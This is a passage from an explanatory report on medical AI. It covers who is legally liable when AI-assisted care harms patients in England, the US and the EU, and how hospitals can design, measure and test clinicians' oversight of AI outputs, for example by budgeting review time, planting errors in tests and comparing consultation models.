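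In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, considered how these rules apply to AI. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) says the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. Its statement does not bind the courts. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine and expects Bolam to remain the central test. A doctor who does not understand the tool well enough, or does not oversee its output properly, risks a finding of negligence.

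If the developer has not disclosed how the tool fails, the doctor's ignorance is partly the developer's fault. The patient's lawyer can still, unfairly, use that ignorance as evidence that the doctor should not have relied on the tool.

The patient must also prove that the negligence probably caused the injury. In this example, they must show that a competent doctor would have admitted them and that earlier antibiotics would probably have saved the leg. Clyde & Co warns that it may be hard to reconstruct what an AI system would have produced if the doctor had used it properly, especially if its answers vary or its developer has since updated it.

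If a negligence claim succeeds, the hospital normally pays. An employer is vicariously liable for negligence closely connected to an employee's work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. NHS Resolution runs the schemes that cover these claims. The schemes still apply when staff use an AI tool the hospital has not approved, provided they use it as part of their job. The schemes do not pay for a clinician's defence against criminal charges of gross negligence.

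The patient can also claim against the hospital for its own failures, such as choosing an unsuitable tool or training staff badly. The Taskforce considers that an NHS trust has a duty of care that it cannot delegate, and Clyde & Co conclude that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its AI tool was defective. But Clyde & Co also expect a claim to fail if the doctor relied on the tool reasonably. The patient may then have to pursue the developer, unless they can show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the tool.

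### Why the developer is harder to sue

Lawton and colleagues explain why this last claim is difficult. The patient has to identify a defect in the product and prove that it caused the harm, which may require expensive experts and access to a system that even its developers cannot fully explain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs the claim, predates modern software. Whether a product is defective under the Act depends on its state when supplied, so the Act fits poorly with a system that its developer updates later. Producers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

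Software may not count as a product under that Act. Clyde & Co think radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, but a chatbot probably would not. So whether a patient can use the Act may depend on whether the hospital bought an algorithm as part of a scanner or as a separate program, even if the injury is the same. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, intends to review the definition of a product.

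The patient could sue the developer for negligence instead, but would have to show that the developer was careless. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the Taskforce does not expect developers of general-purpose models to be liable in most cases for harms they could not have foreseen.

Suing over the doctor's decision is simpler than suing the AI's developer. The medical notes record what the doctor knew and did, other doctors can judge the decision, and the doctor acted shortly before the injury. The doctor's employer can pay damages if the claim succeeds. Lawton and colleagues call the doctor a "softer target" for these reasons. NHS Resolution also considers patients far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer.

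The hospital can try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one party who is liable for damage claim a share from another. The hospital then has to prove that the developer is liable too, which is the same problem the patient had. A promise of repayment in the purchase contract would make recovery easier, but the developer may instead have used the contract to exclude such claims.

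English clinicians can therefore be blamed for harm while bearing little of the financial cost. An NHS hospital doctor will rarely pay compensation personally, but the employer's vicarious liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault. The doctor may have to give evidence, face an investigation by the professional regulator and live with a public judgment that they harmed someone. The financial risk can be greater in private practice, where doctors need their own insurance or indemnity. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* notes that many insurance policies do not mention AI, so a doctor may not know whether a policy covers it until somebody makes a claim.

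The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, argued in a 2026 report that the law could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system (New Law Journal, *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). The society has a financial interest in moving liability to developers. The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce concluded that English law can already deal with harm from AI and does not need a special regime, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). These views conflict less than they seem to, because the Taskforce asked whether existing law can identify someone who is responsible, while the society objects that this will usually be the clinician.

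### How the United States and the European Union differ

American malpractice law also begins with the clinician. The patient usually needs an expert witness to show that the doctor departed from the standard of care, and must prove that this caused the injury. The details vary from state to state. Hospitals are generally liable for the doctors they employ, but many of the doctors who work in them are independent contractors, and private insurance plays a much larger part than in the NHS. Insurers must report any malpractice payment made for a named doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Hospitals consult it when deciding whether to let a doctor practise there, so a settlement can damage a doctor's career even if the insurer pays all of it.

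American patients who sue a developer face additional obstacles. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. The "learned intermediary" doctrine usually lets the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is then expected to protect the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route, and their makers generally do not get this protection.

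The EU will soon make it much easier to bring claims against developers. Its new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product even when it isn't part of a machine. Developers can be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or continued learning under their control. Courts can order developers to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the patient shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

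A developer that breaks mandatory safety rules also faces a presumption that its product is defective. Once Article 14 applies to medical devices, a patient might be able to argue that a developer who made effective oversight impossible had broken such a rule. If that argument succeeded, the oversight duty would help shift liability from the supervising clinician to the developer.

The directive will not make developers pay for every wrong output. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a developer discloses that its system misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists working alone miss more, the system may meet that standard even for a patient whose cancer it misses. Patients can still sue the doctor or the hospital under national law, and the older rules still apply to software placed on the market before the deadline. The United Kingdom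 has left the EU, so it does not have to adopt the directive.

### Very few cases so far

Almost everything written about liability for medical AI is prediction. NHS Resolution says case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for treatment that involves AI. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases about harm from AI of any kind have reached the courts. In the United States, Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) had so few AI decisions to draw on that it examined injuries involving software in general, and found about 50 relevant cases.

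This means the critics' central prediction about clinicians and liability remains largely untested in court. It doesn't show that medical AI rarely harms patients, because malpractice claims can take years, many end in confidential settlements, and a patient may never learn that AI played a part.

### How potential jurors assign blame

Researchers have tried to predict what juries would do by asking the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios. In every scenario, an AI system recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

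When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. But doctors who rejected a recommendation for unusual care and gave the standard treatment instead gained no similar advantage.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, about 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. The share was about 73 percent when an AI system had found the bleed and about 50 percent when the AI had missed it too, although the difference between 50 and 56 percent could be due to chance. Participants judged a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI less harshly if they learned how often the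 system raised false alarms.

That last result is useful for hospitals, because a person who hears only that the AI was right may imagine that it is nearly always right. If they also learn that 95 of every 100 marks are false alarms, dismissing a mark looks much more reasonable. A hospital that records its system's error rates could therefore help its radiologists both in their daily work and in court.

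Both experiments measured first impressions. Participants read short descriptions, usually did not deliberate as a group, and did not hear days of argument between opposing experts. Results in England could also differ, because judges there decide clinical negligence cases without a jury. The experiments are better evidence of how the public views disagreement with AI than of how often doctors will lose in court.

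### Blame for following and blame for refusing

These results suggest that a doctor who relies on AI may be blamed both for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice. A lawyer can ask why they did not check the advice in the first case, or why they ignored a warning on the screen in the second. Legal IT Insider reports that the Taskforce also recognises that a professional may be liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have done so. The Taskforce's example, according to Clyde & Co, is a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours.

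In principle, a doctor who acted reasonably is not liable under negligence law, even if following or rejecting the AI's advice turned out to be wrong. But people who judge a case afterwards know how it ended, and a saved AI output makes the right answer look more obvious than it was.

Dismissing an AI mark also carries more legal risk for a radiologist than following it. Suppose a radiologist dismisses AI marks on 200 women's scans and is right about 199. The remaining woman has cancer and may sue, using the AI's mark as evidence. The other 199 avoided unnecessary tests, but a court will never hear about them. If the radiologist had recalled all 200, one woman's cancer would have been found earlier, and few of the others would have had grounds to sue over a follow-up scan. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a good reason to follow the marks, whether or not that is best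 for patients overall.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) described a different incentive. Doctors are usually safest from liability when they follow the standard of care, so the law encourages them to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. This wastes the system's ability to recognise when a patient needs unusual care. The incentive will change as AI becomes part of the standard of care, because following the AI will then be what most doctors do.

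The law firm Clyde & Co advises clinicians who use chatbots to protect themselves by documenting why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. NHS Resolution wants hospitals to record the reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. This is sensible for an occasional difficult diagnosis, but if a doctor reviewed 40 outputs a day and spent two minutes documenting each, the records would take 80 minutes that the doctor could have spent checking. A hospital could limit this by asking for reasons only when the decision is serious or the doctor and the AI disagree, although asking for reasons when they disagree gives busy doctors another reason to agree.

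### Sharing the cost without weakening care

Hospitals can move some of the cost to developers without new legislation by including an indemnity in the purchase contract, in which the developer promises to repay the hospital if a faulty system leads to a claim. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to agree a clear way to recover money and to require suppliers to hold enough cover, because an indemnity from a small company is worth little if the company cannot pay. Large hospital groups can probably insist on such terms more easily than small clinics can. Even if the developer pays, the patient still has to prove that the doctor was negligent, so any finding of fault is still against the doctor.

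Pooled insurance could also change that, depending on how it is set up. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and software companies to share the risk through an insurance scheme, with contributions based on the expected cost of claims. If the scheme paid whenever AI-related care had caused avoidable harm, patients would not have to work out whether the doctor or the software was to blame. Charging more for systems that caused more harm would give developers a reason to improve them. But insurers need past claims to set a fair price, and hardly any exist. The scheme would also need a rule for deciding which injuries are AI-related when a doctor has read an AI summary, looked at a risk score and then made an ordinary mistake.

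Another option is to make developers directly liable for defects, as the new EU directive does. The United Kingdom has not yet decided whether to do the same. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made its recommendations in September 2026 (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026), but it only advises the medicines and devices regulator and cannot change liability law.

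The main objection to all these proposals is that doctors who are less afraid of liability may take less care. A doctor who knows that a pool or a software company will pay might approve outputs more quickly, and the patient would lose the protection the review was supposed to provide. Parsons and Rodman argue similarly that a doctor with a stake in the outcome reasons differently from a machine.

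Research on malpractice gives this objection limited support. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined US military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers could not sue over their treatment. Doctors there spent about 5 percent less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. None of this research concerned AI, and fear of consequences may matter more when a doctor reviews drafts at the end of a shift than when treating a patient face to face. Still, NHS hospital doctors already work under a scheme that pays for their negligence, and they remain answerable to patients, employers and the professional regulator.

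The objection also leaves out the other parties' incentives. If the doctor is the easiest person to blame, the developer has less reason to fix a fault and the hospital has less reason to provide time for checking. It makes more sense to put liability on whoever could have prevented the error. A doctor who sends a drafted message without reading it should still be liable. The developer and the hospital should be liable for errors that can be found only by comparing many patients, such as lower accuracy in one group.

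## How can a designer tell whether a supervisory task is achievable?

A hospital can assess whether a reviewer could prevent an error before the error harms someone. It can work out what it is asking the reviewer to do, then test whether ordinary staff can do it.

The four conditions for meaningful oversight mentioned earlier come from a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. As Duke Health summarises it, a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess what it produces, is allowed to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) gives the commentary's more technical terms, including "cognitive space" for the second condition. This term describes what a reviewer needs better than "time" does, because a nurse who has three minutes to review an output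 but answers two call bells during them can't give it enough attention.

Any hospital can claim in a policy that it meets these conditions. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not demonstrate effective oversight. A designer therefore needs evidence from the ward that the conditions are met.

### Looking for the four conditions on a ward

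A nurse supervising a system should be able to say what it measures, which problems it cannot detect, and what to check when it raises an alarm, but does not need to understand its mathematics. A designer can test this by asking a few nurses during an ordinary shift, preferably including some who missed the training day. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. A hospital could therefore give its staff a thorough technical document that leaves out what they need to know.

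Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how UC Davis Health gave patients on a bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor called BioButton in 2023. It tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and sent alerts when they changed. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found the alerts too vague to act on. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe objected that changes in those measurements come late in this kind of stroke, after signs like slurred speech that the sensor could not detect. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

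A designer can check whether staff have enough time for a supervisory task by measuring how long a proper check takes, multiplying that by the number of outputs that arrive, and comparing the result with the staff time on the rota. These measurements have to come from busy shifts. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, a figure the hospital could easily check by counting. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

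The most useful evidence of authority is a list of recent objections to AI outputs, showing who objected and what happened next. If only senior doctors appear on the list, or there is no list, a junior nurse may have the right to object in policy but not in practice. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American that he was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure set off a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

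Hart knew enough to spot the problem and examined the patient in time. But he had no recognised way to stop the order, so the patient's safety depended on his willingness to disobey and on a doctor being within earshot. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its teams' judgement and does not replace it.

A clinician with the authority to object to an output can intervene in practice only if the objection takes effect in time. A designer can test this by having a nurse reject an output in a drill and timing how long the resulting order, message or appointment takes to be cancelled. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. Otherwise nobody will dare to switch it off.

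Systems that act by themselves make this condition harder to meet. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The head of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse testified to the City Council that nurses must still check its work. If they check after the call, the patient has already heard any mistake, and a nurse has to call back before the patient acts on it. Nobody has reported such a failure at Mount Sinai. More generally, the clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors.

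### How support and attention wear away

A hospital can meet all four conditions when it launches a system and fail them a year later. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, based on 40 interviews with 35 people working on healthcare AI in England, calls part of this problem "supervisory degradation", meaning that the organisation gives too little support to the people supervising AI. One interviewee proposed an "AI nurse" to supervise these systems. A developer considered the risks "quite minimal" because nobody would deploy AI without supervision. If a hospital's managers reason the same way, they will see little need to pay for the support that supervision requires.

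The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before hospitals used language models widely, and only six participants were clinicians. The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, examined what happens to AI documentation tools once they become routine. They suggest that clinicians have a limited "verification budget", the mental effort they are willing to put into checking the tool. When errors require more checking than that, clinicians stop trusting the tool altogether. One called its output "untrustworthy garbage". Managers can also use up the budget by filling the time saved with extra appointments. One clinician described a job offer that included AI tools but expected at least 21 patients a day.

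This evidence is thin. Atiku and Olakotan searched 2,645 passages on the discussion site Reddit and kept 39, all from five discussions. They did not follow any clinician over time or measure how carefully anyone checked. The posts are also mainly about people who rejected a tool. A clinician who loses patience might instead sign notes without reading them, which is worse for patients and which few people would admit, even anonymously.

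*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites some more direct evidence of declining attention. Clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications were repeated, and doctors performing colonoscopies became less responsive to repeated AI prompts. A hospital that tests its reviewers only in the launch week would miss such a decline, so it should repeat the test after a few months and again after a year.

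### Taking the task apart

Human factors specialists study how people work with equipment and try to fit the job to what people can do. To analyse a supervisory task, a specialist would list the errors the AI might make and ask, for each one, what evidence would reveal it, who holds that evidence, how long it takes to check, and what happens if the reviewer objects.

The four conditions describe an oversight arrangement in general. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* takes a similar approach to a single checking duty, comparing it with the information, time and authority of the person who has it. The same task can therefore be reasonable for a specialist nurse on a quiet morning and impossible for an agency nurse at night. The paper uses newborns leaving intensive care as its test case.

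Suppose software drafts the discharge letter for such a baby and a nurse has to approve it. Part of the analysis might look like this, though the times are invented.

| Possible error | Evidence that reveals it | Who holds the evidence | Time to check | After an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose of a medicine | Prescription chart | Reviewing nurse | 1 minute | Nurse corrects the letter |
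| Missing heart scan appointment | Cardiologist's letter | Reviewing nurse, if the letter has arrived | 3 minutes | Nurse adds the appointment |
| Letter wrongly states that the parents can manage tube feeding | Watching the parents do it | Nurse who taught them | 20 minutes, or a phone call | Doctor decides whether to delay discharge |
| Follow-up missing more often for families who need an interpreter | Comparison of many letters | Nobody on the ward | Impossible in a single review | Hospital investigates the software |

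A rule that makes the nurse responsible for the accuracy of the letter covers all four rows. But the nurse can reliably check only the first row, and the second if the cardiologist's letter has arrived. The third is achievable if the nurse can reach the colleague who taught the parents, and if the doctor will take the nurse's objection seriously even when another baby needs the bed. The fourth needs a different kind of check.

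The nurses and other professionals whose online discussions the paper analysed described similar difficulties. They said that knowledge about whether a baby was ready to go home was spread across records, staff, observations at the bedside and the family, while responsibility could fall on one person. But several described arrangements that worked well because they could refer a problem to someone with more authority. A reviewer doesn't need to hold every piece of evidence or have the final say, provided that the people who do are available. (The paper analysed 64 Reddit discussions and did not observe AI being used for these discharges. Atiku and Olakotan also contributed to it, so its warnings about workload are not independent confirmation of theirs.)

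The hospital should then write the job down. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what to specify: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to override or reverse a decision, and how they record the review. For the discharge letter, the job description could be "the nurse checks the doses and appointments and telephones the teaching nurse about feeding", but "a clinician reviews the letter" would be too vague.

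### Sixty notes and 45 minutes

Before buying software, hospitals can use the times in the table to calculate whether staff will have time to check its output. If software drafts 60 notes a day for a clinic and a full check of each takes three minutes, checking them all takes 180 minutes. If the clinic allots only 45 minutes, its staff can fully check 15 notes or look at all 60 for 45 seconds each.

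Three minutes may be optimistic, since clinicians in the simulation described earlier took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that speed, 45 minutes would be enough for ten notes.

The clinic could produce fewer drafts, but that would take more staff time than allowing the full 180 minutes to check all 60. If the software drafted only 15 notes, staff could check them in 45 minutes, but they would have to write the other 45 notes themselves. At five minutes each, that would take 225 minutes, for a total of 270.

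Another option is a quicker check, but the clinic would have to cut it from three minutes to 45 seconds. Displaying the evidence better might help, for instance by linking each statement to its source in the record. However, *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* warns that links and explanations help only reviewers who have the expertise, time and authority to use them. The clinic could also narrow the check to allergies, medicines and follow-up, as long as it stops claiming that a clinician has reviewed the whole note.

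Sampling means fully checking some of the notes and accepting the rest. If six of the 60 notes contain a serious error, a random sample of 15 will on average include one or two of the six. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of the errors they look at will find about one, and the other five will stay in the records. Sampling is therefore a poor way to protect individual patients, but a good way to measure the software's error rate. If staff checked 15 random notes a day for 20 days and found no serious errors in those 300 notes, the clinic could be fairly confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1 percent, assuming the checks missed none. A clinician interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* suggested continually auditing 10 percent of images. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that administrative tasks might need only a later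 audit, while diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks before anyone acts. By that standard, sampling would suit appointment reminders, but a note that lists drug allergies would need a full check before anyone relied on it.

Adding three people with 45 minutes each could also close the gap, by bringing the total to 180 minutes. But someone who was not in the consultation cannot tell from the note that the software left out what the patient said about chest pain. The extra reviewers would need a recording or transcript, and three minutes would no longer be enough.

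Any of these choices reduces the savings that justified the purchase. If staff take five minutes to write a note, 60 notes take 300 minutes. Fully checking 60 drafts takes 180 minutes, which saves 120. A clinic that allots only 45 minutes for checking appears to save 255 minutes, but 135 of those are checking that doesn't get done.

### When correcting takes longer than writing

The budget above covers only checking, but a reviewer who finds a problem also has to fix it. Based on an analysis of 146,000 patient portal conversations, Dartmouth reported that doctors may spend more time editing AI replies than they would writing their own. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), supports a more cautious version of this claim.

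The researchers set aside about 144,000 of the conversations for training models and tested the resulting drafts on 700 cases. For each case, they compared an AI draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The best models reduced this editing by only 25 to 26 percent. On one set of 100 messages, the best commercial model's drafts contained 43 percent of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20 percent of the draft was worth keeping, so the clinician would have to read and delete the other 80 percent.

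Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, estimates that editing 75 percent of a draft may take a doctor longer than writing from scratch, and that drafts will help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30 percent. The best drafts in the experiment were close to the 75 percent threshold, although the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

Nobody timed a doctor, however, and the hospital did not use the drafts for live messages. Doctors who work with Burdick say that AI drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The measure also counts every difference from the clinician's own reply as an edit, even when the draft would have been acceptable. Seegmiller and colleagues found that using one clinician's reply as a draft for another reduced editing by only 24 percent on this measure, though few doctors would rewrite three quarters of a competent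 colleague's message. The models have also improved since then. A hospital should time its own staff before relying on either the pessimistic or the optimistic figure.

The paper is more useful as a guide to what reviewers should look for. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, but the smaller models, without special guidance, did so in only 2 percent of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, compared with 34 percent of clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI suggested adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked each sentence of that draft for accuracy might have found nothing wrong, so the list of possible errors should include missing questions.

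### Planting errors before launch

An analysis on paper can show that a task is impossible, but not whether people will do a possible task well. To find that out, a hospital can run a seeded error test, planting errors as researchers did in the experiments described earlier, but with its own staff and software.

The hospital can collect realistic test material by first running the system in the background, where its outputs do not affect care. Participants in the English interviews called such a system a "ghost reader" of medical images. Specialists then establish which outputs are correct and plant errors taken from the task analysis, including omissions. The reviewers should be the people who will do the job, with the same software, workload and interruptions they will have on the ward, because volunteers who are enthusiastic about AI and have time to spare will make the task look more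 achievable than it is.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision, so that the hospital can see which mistakes the AI helped to fix and which correct decisions became incorrect. The test should also cover the whole task, including the scanning. In an experiment the paper describes, twenty operators scanned the same five patients, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator. A test with ready-made images would not have shown this variation.

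Suppose reviewers see 500 outputs, 50 of which contain planted errors. They catch 35 of the errors and wrongly change 9 of the 450 correct outputs, so their detection rate is 70 percent and their wrong override rate is 2 percent. Even at these seemingly good rates, if only 2 percent of outputs are wrong in real use, the same reviewers would fix 14 errors in every 1,000 outputs but wrongly change about 20 correct ones. By the accuracy condition given earlier, the check would then be worthwhile only if missed errors did more harm than wrong overrides.

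Review times help explain why reviewers missed the other 15 errors. If they spent 20 seconds on outputs that need three minutes, they probably lacked time or had stopped looking carefully. If they spent five minutes and still missed the error, they may have lacked the evidence or the knowledge to recognise it. The hospital should also ask reviewers why they let errors through, because some may have noticed an error but feared the consequences of stopping it. Those reviewers need more authority rather than faster software.

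The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could easily be from about 48 to 85 percent. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 percent. But if errors are as rare as in real use, say 2 percent of outputs, a test with 100 errors needs 5,000 outputs, or 250 hours of reviewing at three minutes each. A hospital can save time by planting errors at a higher rate, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are frequent, so it should treat the result as a best case.

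### Testing after launch

A designer can instead spread the planted errors over months of ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did when they inserted old mammograms into radiologists' daily reading. This gives a more realistic detection rate but raises ethical problems that a simulation does not.

The most serious risk of planting errors is that one might reach a patient. A hospital should never alter the output for a real patient and hope that the reviewer notices. It can instead use invented patients or old cases, keep them out of the real medical record, and have the software block any resulting order or message. Even then, planted notes take up reviewers' time. Twenty notes at three minutes each take an hour, which matters on a ward that has only 45 minutes a day for checking.

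The hospital should tell staff that it runs such tests and what it will do with the results, but not which cases are planted. If managers disciplined a nurse who had 45 seconds to find an error and missed it, the test would become another way to blame the person with the least control. Reporting results for the whole team and publishing review times alongside the detection rate would each reduce this danger. Planted errors may also make clinicians suspicious of correct outputs, so the hospital should watch for a rise in wrong overrides.

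Hospitals can learn a lot without planting errors, by having experts review real cases afterwards. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe such a review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used a language model. The reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. The clinicians therefore kept at most 48 of them, or 42 percent, out of the record. Because this figure comes from real care and the model's own errors, it is more realistic than the results of most experiments. But the experts can count only the errors they recognise, and they find them too late to help the patient.

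For routine monitoring, Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest tracking how often clinicians follow wrong advice, how often they override outputs, how long they take, and how many outputs nobody has dealt with. They also want hospitals to decide in advance what will trigger action and what the action will be. For example, a hospital might restrict the system and redesign the review if the detection rate falls below 60 percent for two months. If it sets no limit beforehand, managers who have already paid for the software will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

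### Agreement is a poor measure of benefit

The share of AI outputs that clinicians accept is a poor guide to whether supervision works, although hospitals can collect it easily. An acceptance rate of 98 percent could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and a low rate could mean that clinicians are careful or that they dislike the software. A seeded error test avoids this ambiguity because the hospital knows which outputs are wrong.

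*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection that also applies to seeded tests. Experiments usually treat the clinician's decision as a choice between accepting and rejecting the AI's answer, but in practice clinicians may follow part of a recommendation or use it as a reason to look again. A doctor might accept a wrong diagnosis for now and order a blood test that reveals the mistake the next day. A seeded test that stopped at the first decision would count this as a failure, although the patient might be no worse off. AI can also help clinicians with things these tests do not measure, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

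They want researchers to keep such measures, but to make the experiments more realistic and track whether clinicians achieve their larger goal. For a sepsis alarm, researchers could let participants order tests and return to the patient, then measure whether patients with sepsis would have received antibiotics in time.

The two kinds of measure gave very different results in the Kenyan clinics. More than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the documentation, which suggests weak supervision. Yet a later randomised trial there with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI. Clinicians may have written down some bad advice without acting on it, the model may have prevented about as much harm as it caused, or the trial may have been too short or too small to detect rare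 injuries. A hospital would have needed both measures to learn that its reviewers were letting dangerous advice through and that its patients were doing better than those missed errors suggested.

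## How should AI output be shown so that a clinician can judge it?

If a seeded error test shows that reviewers miss too many errors, a hospital can give them more time or change what they see on screen. The software could present facts without a recommendation, link each statement to its source, warn that an output may be wrong, or withhold its output until the clinician has made a decision. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides such measures into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that show them how reliable the AI is. Explanations belong to the second group, and the experiments described earlier suggest that they often fail to expose a wrong output.

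### Six versions of a consultation

Several of the researchers who described clinicians as "liability sinks" have since tested alternatives to the standard model they criticised. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results of Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project that compared six models of a consultation. The MPS Foundation, set up by the Medical Protection Society, funded the project.

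| Model | What the AI provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and reaches a decision |
| 2. Prevalent | A recommendation | Talks with the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| 3. No recommendation | Relevant facts from the record, such as risk figures | Talks with the patient and reaches a decision |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Relevant facts and a recommendation | Talks with the patient and reaches a decision |
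| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | A plan already agreed in a conversation between the AI and the patient | Signs off the plan, or rejects it and sees the patient |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | A record of the AI's conversation with the patient, with recommendations and context | Talks with the patient again before any decision |

Twenty-one NHS doctors took part, ranging from specialty trainees with two years' experience to consultants. Each held three mock consultations with actors as patients in about two hours, using a different model each time. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start insulin, and the obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the AI outputs in advance, rather than using a working AI, and displayed them inside a realistic patient record, a method known as "Wizard of Oz".

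Each specialty had three scenarios. The AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance in one and contradicted it in another. In the third, the right course was unclear, and the AI offered only one of the reasonable options because it had oversimplified the case.

One of the obstetric patients had previously given birth at 26 weeks and had a vertical scar, which is a well-established reason to avoid a vaginal birth. The AI recommended a vaginal birth anyway. A doctor who saw this recommendation without supporting information said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot".

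The doctors generally preferred Model 3, which gave them facts and left the decision to them. They liked having exact risk figures that they would not have remembered themselves and could show to the patient. They disliked recommendations that reduced a complicated choice to one answer or ignored what mattered to the patient, such as a traumatic earlier birth. Some complained about having to search through the AI's conversations with patients in Model 6. Model 5 was designed for efficiency but saved no appointments, because every doctor chose to see the patient instead of just signing off the plan. Doctors with a full waiting room might be more willing to sign.

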